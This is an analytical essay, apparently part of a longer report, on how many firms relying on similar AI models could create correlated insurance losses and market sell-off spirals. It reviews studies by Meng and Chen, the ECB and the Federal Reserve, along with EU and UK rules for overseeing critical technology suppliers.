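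If all 1,000 firms depend on one model, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion at once about once in a hundred years. It must have that money available every year. If investors want an 8% return for providing it, that adds about $80 million a year to the expected claims. Each firm would pay around $90,000 a year to insure against an average annual loss of $10,000, and most would probably refuse.

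In practice an insurer would limit how much it pays for any one event. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a related concern from Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers. Storms and earthquakes strike limited areas, so an insurer can spread its customers over several regions, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect customers in every country and industry at once.

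The Zurich report groups AI risks by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Existing policies can in principle cover limited losses with a clear cause. The CrowdStrike outage also had a clear cause, but it hit thousands of firms at once, and Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses. Insurers may struggle to price even a small loss when nobody can say why a model erred or who is liable. The hardest case is a loss with unclear causes that spreads across the whole economy, for instance if many firms' models had been making the same subtle error for a year.

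Insurance policies may also not fully cover an event like the June suspension. Many cover an interruption only after it has lasted several hours, and some exclude losses caused by government orders. A firm could therefore be insured against a long cloud outage but not against a three-week suspension ordered by a government.

Zurich suggests watching insurers for early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions. Reuters reported in August that, according to Cueto, several insurers, including QBE and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. This is mildly reassuring, but insurers may not have had enough claims to learn from.

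For the largest losses, Zurich and St. Gallen think governments may have to share the cost, as some already do for natural disasters and terrorism. If a government's own order caused the interruption, it would then have to pay for part of the damage, which could lead it to consider the cost beforehand. But the US government would have no such reason to consider British firms, because a British scheme would share their losses.

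## Banks and investors that rely on the same AI

In financial markets, a fund that sells shares lowers their price for every other fund that holds them, so one firm's decision can directly harm others. Similar AI models could help cause a crisis by leading many funds to sell at once, even if every model is working normally and giving its owner reasonable advice.

### How sales lead to more sales

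Suppose ten funds hold the same shares and use similar models. Whenever the price falls by 1%, each fund's model triggers the sale of $5 million of shares. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%.

Bad news now takes 2% off the price. The ten funds sell $100 million of shares, which lowers the price by another 1%. They respond by selling $50 million more, which takes off a further 0.5%, and so on. The steps keep shrinking, and the total fall approaches 4%, twice what the news alone would have caused. If each 1% fall leads to sales that lower the price by a further *r*%, then

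total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − *r*).

In this example *r* is 0.5. If four of the ten funds had models that bought $5 million of shares at each 1% fall, net sales would be only $10 million, *r* would be 0.1 and the total fall would be about 2.2%. If there were twenty similar funds and all of them sold, *r* would be 1, and the price would keep falling until somebody else bought or the funds had nothing left to sell.

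Borrowing can force a fund to sell shares regardless of what its model recommends. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its investors' money and $80 million of debt. After a 4% fall, the shares are worth $96 million and the investors' part is worth $16 million. To get back to $4 of debt for each $1 of investors' money, the fund has to sell $16 million of shares, a sixth of what it holds, to repay debt.

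Similar models can make this worse long before any crisis by leading funds to buy the same shares. If one fund is then forced to sell, the value of what the others own falls.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something like this happened in the week of August 6, 2007, to hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models. These funds typically bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, to make money whether the overall market rose or fell. On Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, many of them lost more than had seemed possible based on their models.

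In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT investigated the losses. They couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which bought shares that had just done badly and bet against those that had just done well. It lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on the three days, then gained 5.92% on Friday. Borrowing at the levels common at the time would have made the losses about four times as large.

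At four times those returns, a fund that kept its positions would have been down about 25% by Thursday evening but only about 7% by Friday evening. A fund that sold everything on Thursday would have missed the recovery. The rapid recovery suggests that the shares had fallen because funds were selling them, not because the companies were worth less.

Khandani and Lo hypothesized that at least one large fund had sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. The sales would have moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds would then have sold too. Only the funds' own records could confirm this.

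This happened without a common supplier. The funds had built their own models, but from much the same published research and price data, and had hired people with similar training. The damage was limited. Share prices overall rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, and most of the losses fell on the funds' investors. A similar spiral among banks would be more dangerous, because households and businesses depend on banks for payments and loans.

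### What US investment managers' holdings show

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate that AI makes the losses in rare, severe market falls 18% to 54% larger. This estimate is the output of a theoretical model, not a measurement of losses in real crashes. Their data are the quarterly reports of shareholdings that large investment managers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and cover 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024.

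In the model, each investor estimates what an asset is worth. People's errors are independent of each other, while investors who use AI share part of their error:

AI estimate = true value + ρ × shared error + √(1 − ρ²) × own error.

If many AI investors trade at once, their own errors roughly cancel out but the shared error does not. The model also assumes that a wrong price changes what the asset is really worth:

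next period's value = this period's value + β × (price − value), before any news.

A fall in a company's share price can reduce the company's actual value, because the company may then have to pay more to borrow, which hurts its business. With β at 0.28, a price that is $10 too low reduces that value by $2.80. Later AI models will then be trained on data in which the mistaken low estimate turned out to be partly right.

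Meng and Chen combine these effects in one number, *r* = φρβ ÷ λ, where φ is the share of investors who use AI and λ measures how far a trade moves the price. Losses in a crash are then 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times as large as they would be without AI, the same formula as for the ten funds. Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives multipliers of 1.18 and 1.54, the source of the 18% and 54% increases in losses.

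| Input | Estimate | Basis | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investors using AI (φ) | 0.70 | The trend toward similar holdings | Holdings can become similar without AI |
| Shared part of AI errors (ρ) | 0.60 | Returns differ 36% less between AI users than between other investors | Assumes that AI users' own errors are about as large as other people's |
| Effect of price on value (β) | 0.28 | How long prices stay away from the value that analysts' forecasts imply | Investors who learn gradually would produce the same pattern |

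These three estimates multiply to about 0.118. To get *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, λ has to be between about 0.34 and 0.78, but Meng and Chen do not list λ among the three parameters estimated from data. If λ were 1, the extra loss would be 13%.

Meng and Chen's use of λ is also puzzling. They define it as the inverse of market depth (the market's ability to absorb large trades), so a higher λ should mean that each sale moves the price further, which makes the spiral worse for the ten funds. But in their formula, *r* falls as λ rises, so the spiral is milder. They also interpret a fall in λ as a loss of depth, when by their definition it would be a gain. Until somebody resolves this, the 18–54% range is a poor basis for policy.

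The result depends entirely on β. If prices had no effect on value, the multiplier would be exactly 1, and AI users' shared errors would make prices more volatile without amplifying losses in a crash. Meng and Chen acknowledge that β is their least directly identified parameter. But their formula leaves out forced sales by funds that have borrowed, so the true multiplier could be higher than their estimate.

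### Did AI make portfolios more alike?

The holdings data give more direct evidence that managers' portfolios have become more alike. Meng and Chen scored the similarity between two managers' portfolios from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (the same assets in the same proportions). The average score for managers with at least $500 million rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. During the pandemic in mid-2020, the average score reached 0.131.

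AI is only one possible cause. Large technology companies grew much faster than the rest of the US market in those years, so managers who kept their shares in Apple and Microsoft ended up with more similar portfolios. More money also went into funds that copy a market index. Meng and Chen report checks for both explanations.

The researchers had no direct record of which managers used AI, so they relied on the language in regulatory filings. The number of filings that mention "artificial intelligence" rose from 196 in 2013 to 3,753 in 2018. In annual data, this number has a correlation of 0.55 with portfolio similarity, but any two things that grew over those years would be correlated. Managers may also mention AI to impress clients, or use it without mentioning it.

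To separate the effect of AI from other causes, Meng and Chen used an *instrument*, a variable that should affect portfolios only through the use of AI. For each manager, they took the share of the 2013–2015 portfolio invested in the 50 most widely held securities, as a sign of openness to technology. They multiplied this share by the average similarity of all other managers' portfolios in each later quarter.

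This instrument probably affects similarity directly. Suppose one manager starts with 60% of a portfolio in the most popular shares and another with 10%. If popular shares then double in price, the first manager's portfolio will look more like everyone else's, even if neither manager has used AI. Meng and Chen recognise this as the main threat to their method. They ran six checks, including one on managers with no index-tracking investments and one that replaced AI with words such as "blockchain". They also tried a second instrument based on the chip maker Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but it uses the same measure of openness to technology. They describe the result as suggestive.

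The main comparison also ends in December 2022, about a month after the release of ChatGPT. If AI influenced these portfolios, it was mostly older machine learning, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when many managers consult the same few language models.

Another of their results is harder to explain by the popularity of certain shares. In turbulent quarters, the differences in returns among managers who didn't appear to use AI grew by 41%, while those among apparent AI users grew by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. One would expect this if AI users make the same mistakes in good times and bad. But there were few turbulent quarters, and holdings reported once a quarter don't show what managers did during a crash.

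### Why managers might converge on AI anyway

Meng and Chen's model also includes reputational herding, which puts pressure on fund managers to use AI once most others do. As this pressure grows, adoption may rise gradually and then jump, because the last managers who preferred human judgment switch to AI at about the same time.

In the model, people also lose skill when they rely on AI. Fewer people would then be good at making judgments themselves, so managers would return to human judgment only if the pressure fell below its original level.

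These results show what could happen under the model's assumptions. When Meng and Chen simulated 500 institutions, the share using AI rose from 10% to about 40%, well short of the near-universal adoption that the theory allows. A quiet market may still be poor evidence of safety. In the simulation, ordinary price swings were about the same at every level of AI use, but the largest fall grew from 14% when few institutions used fairly independent AI to 40% when nearly all used similar AI.

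It is rarely clear whether AI caused a real crash. Meng and Chen mention the 12.4% fall of Japan's Nikkei index on one day in August 2024, but many investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen were reversing their trades then, which could explain the fall without AI. They also mention Lyft, whose shares rose 67% in after-hours trading because of a typing error in its results. That is a clearer example of many traders acting on the same wrong information, although people as well as programs could have been misled by it.

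### AI investors that withdraw from a fund

Simulations can show how AI investors react to each other, which holdings data cannot. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank (ECB), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI programs play mutual fund investors deciding whether to withdraw their money. If many investors withdraw, those who stay can lose money, so an investor may leave a healthy fund just because they expect others to leave.

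They compared two types of AI. *Q-learning* programs learn by trial and error, as some trading programs do. Language models read a description of the situation and reason about it.

The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough that they didn't need to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

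Suppose withdrawing from a fund always pays 1, while staying pays 2 four times out of five and otherwise nothing. Staying is better on average, because it pays 1.6. A program keeps a score for each choice and moves it halfway toward the latest payoff. If its score for staying is 1.6 and the fund then fails, the score drops to 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gets for withdrawing. The program then usually withdraws, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its score for staying.

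Language models never withdrew from a strong fund, but their behaviour was unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling. In that case, economic theory allows for either everyone staying or everyone leaving. Some models left and some stayed because, despite having identical instructions, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

Anand and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness because it makes a fund's survival hard to predict. But it can also protect the fund. If half of the investors stay, the fund has to sell fewer assets and may survive. The disagreement also shows that investors can use the same model and still make different decisions.

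The disagreement largely disappeared when each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. This gave the models a reason to prefer one outcome, and they tended to take the same action. Real investors usually have some information of their own, so their language models may agree more often than the models given identical instructions did. The Q-learning programs ignored the extra information.

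The danger in these simulations came from how the programs learned rather than from who supplied them. Two banks could each write their own Q-learning program and still both rush to withdraw money from the same fund. However, a bank would normally limit what such a program could do, and the simulations had no human managers, trading halts or central bank to restrain the investors.

### Whether AI follows the crowd less than people do

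An important objection to these worries is that people already panic and follow fashions, and AI might do so less. Hansen and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave four language models a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, and compared the models' choices with the professionals'.

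The players traded an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each player received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades, and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the simpler version of the game, the price already fully reflected earlier trades, so the best choice was always to follow one's own signal. The AI models fully followed it in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals.

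In another version, the asset usually stayed at its starting value of 50, and only the traders knew when it had changed. The price then responded too slowly to their trades, so copying other traders was sometimes profitable. The professionals followed the crowd against their own signal in about 6% of decisions. The AI models never did, and followed their own signal in 97% of decisions.

The models' apparent independence came partly from an error. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded before. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was right either way. Following the crowd would have been the profitable choice in more than a third of the models' decisions, and they missed every such opportunity.

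When Hansen and Lee told the models how to make the most profitable decisions, the models followed the crowd 47% of the time. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15, and its standard deviation from 6.5 to 14.2. A bank that used AI for trading would want the higher profit, so it would probably give its models similar instructions. The four models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models that reason better may take account of earlier trades without such instructions, which would make them more profitable and more likely to herd.

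Herding of this kind isn't always harmful. If many investors leave a bank that really is insolvent, they are using each other's information well. But Hansen and Lee note that even profitable herding can speed up price movements that later reverse.

The models also had a familiar bias about colour. When a green signal meant good news and a red one bad news, they followed their signal almost every time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the models followed their signal in only 51% of decisions and did the opposite in 25%. If many banks used these models, a confusing label in a common data source could mislead all of them at once.

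The experiment tests whether AI copies other traders, which is only one way for funds to make the same trade. In the version where copying could be profitable, three of the four models followed their private signal every time. If four funds used those models and received the same news, they would all make the same trade without looking at each other's trades. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this effect of using similar models.

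AI may therefore reduce bubbles caused by investors copying one another while increasing the risk from shared information and shared errors. In tests, leading language models from competing developers have often made the same mistakes, so buying from different developers would not remove that risk.

### What central banks have observed and what they fear

Official reports on AI in finance contain more warnings than observations, but they do show that financial firms use AI widely, mostly for tasks other than trading. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

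Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* to advise the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They reported that asset managers used AI mainly to support human decisions, and that the few funds that advertised their use of AI had performed no better or worse than others. In 2024, half of the insurers in an EU survey used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 banks, most were neither using nor planning to use AI for the tasks listed, but the survey is too old to be a good guide to banks today.

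Figures for trading look much higher. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that programs based on machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. People may still decide what investors own, as when a pension fund's manager chooses to sell a share and leaves a program to split the sale into small orders.

The official data also show that firms depend on a few suppliers. In the British survey, the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that ECB research from November 2026 found growing use of AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing investments. The researchers also called for better data on how firms use AI, so the central bank doesn't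 know exactly how dependent firms are.

The ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* linked higher operational risk to cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's researchers think that banks using the same technology for different tasks could still face shared risks. A bank that doesn't use AI could also lose money if the businesses it lends to depend on a supplier that fails.

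In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, published by the ECB, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that wide adoption of AI might increase herding and make markets move together more. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that firms could take similar positions and act alike under stress, and that a trading model might learn to profit from market turmoil and help cause it.

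Cecchetti and colleagues ranked the features of AI that could make financial crises worse. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the small number of suppliers second and the use of similar models third. The ranking is a judgment, because no crisis has yet provided data for it, and they say it is too early to tell what effects AI might have.

Financial firms may also be copying each other, though the evidence is thin. The BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary written for supervisors, lists the desire to stay competitive as one reason for adopting AI. That desire could just be fear of rivals, which doesn't push banks toward the same model.

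### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial supervisors have traditionally regulated banks and insurers rather than the companies that supply them. The EU changed this with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave a supplier of critical services. The EU's financial authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. When deciding whether to designate a supplier, they consider how much harm its failure would do, which institutions rely on it, and how easily those institutions could replace it.

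The authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and companies such as IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models, though Google and Microsoft also develop them. A bank that used Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud was therefore getting them from an overseen company, while a bank that bought them directly from Anthropic was not. The authorities update the list every year, so they can add AI developers as banks come to depend on them.

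They can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier obstructs them, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue every day for up to six months. A company with annual revenue of €365 billion could be fined up to €10 million a day.

A supplier can refuse to follow a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using the service. They may find this hard to do with the most important suppliers, because it would cause the interruption that the law is meant to prevent.

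The United Kingdom has a separate regime for "critical third parties". Its rules took effect in January 2025 but bind only the companies that the Treasury designates. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed it to act. Regulators can require a designated company to test how it would cope with a disruption, report serious incidents and follow their directions. They can also publicly criticise the company or restrict its services to financial firms, but unlike the EU authorities, they can't fine it.

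The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlation between markets as separate weaknesses in its 2024 report on AI. The Board can only make recommendations, and each country decides whether to adopt them.

### Rules for outages and rules for similar models

DORA and the British regime deal mainly with interruptions and security failures. If a cloud provider has poor backups, an inspector can find the problem and recommend a fix. But suppose a hundred banks use the same model, which runs perfectly and leads them all to sell the same bond. No service has failed and no data has leaked, so these rules give supervisors little reason to intervene.

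Rules on supplier concentration don't solve this problem either. A bank could comply by buying from two developers whose models would both give a sell signal. The quantitative funds of 2007 had no common supplier that an authority could have designated.

Other rules cover part of the gap. Supervisors check banks' risk models, but mostly one bank at a time. A model that is accurate for each bank can still lead them all to sell at once. Cecchetti and colleagues note that current AI policies, including the EU's AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, so they may not do enough about systemic risk.

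A joint stress test would address similarity more directly. Supervisors could give many banks and funds the same imaginary shock, ask what their AI systems would do, and add up the sales. The Bank of England has run a comparable exercise with about 50 financial firms, though it wasn't about AI. Meng and Chen propose testing what would happen if many AI models made the same error. Such a test could reveal that most firms would try to sell the same bonds to each other, which no firm could find out alone.

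Meng and Chen also suggest limiting how similar the AI models of the most important institutions can be, with a tentative maximum of 0.5 for ρ. In their simulations, reducing ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 cut the multiplier for crash losses from 1.52 to 1.08. This estimate has the same weaknesses as their others. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because supervisors would have to measure similarity before a crisis. A bank might also have to replace its best model with a less accurate one because its rivals had chosen the same model.

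Requiring that human judgment carry some weight in decisions worked better than any other single rule in those simulations, reducing price swings by 26%. But people may be less independent in practice than they are in the model, especially if they have lost the habit of questioning the AI. Slowing down trades made the simulated market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not take their place.

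Some existing tools work regardless of why firms sell together. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a large fall, and new capital and liquidity requirements. A halt gives buyers time to appear, but one triggered by a fall in the overall market index would not have helped in August 2007, because the index rose during the first two days of losses.

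Limits on borrowing would have helped more. The fund that had borrowed $80 million to buy $100 million of shares had to sell $16 million of them after a 4% fall to return to its original ratio of debt to investors' money. If it had borrowed only $50 million, it would have had to sell $4 million. Supervisors can set limits like this for banks without knowing which AI models they use or how similar those models are. Many hedge funds face no comparable limit, although their lenders can refuse to lend them more.
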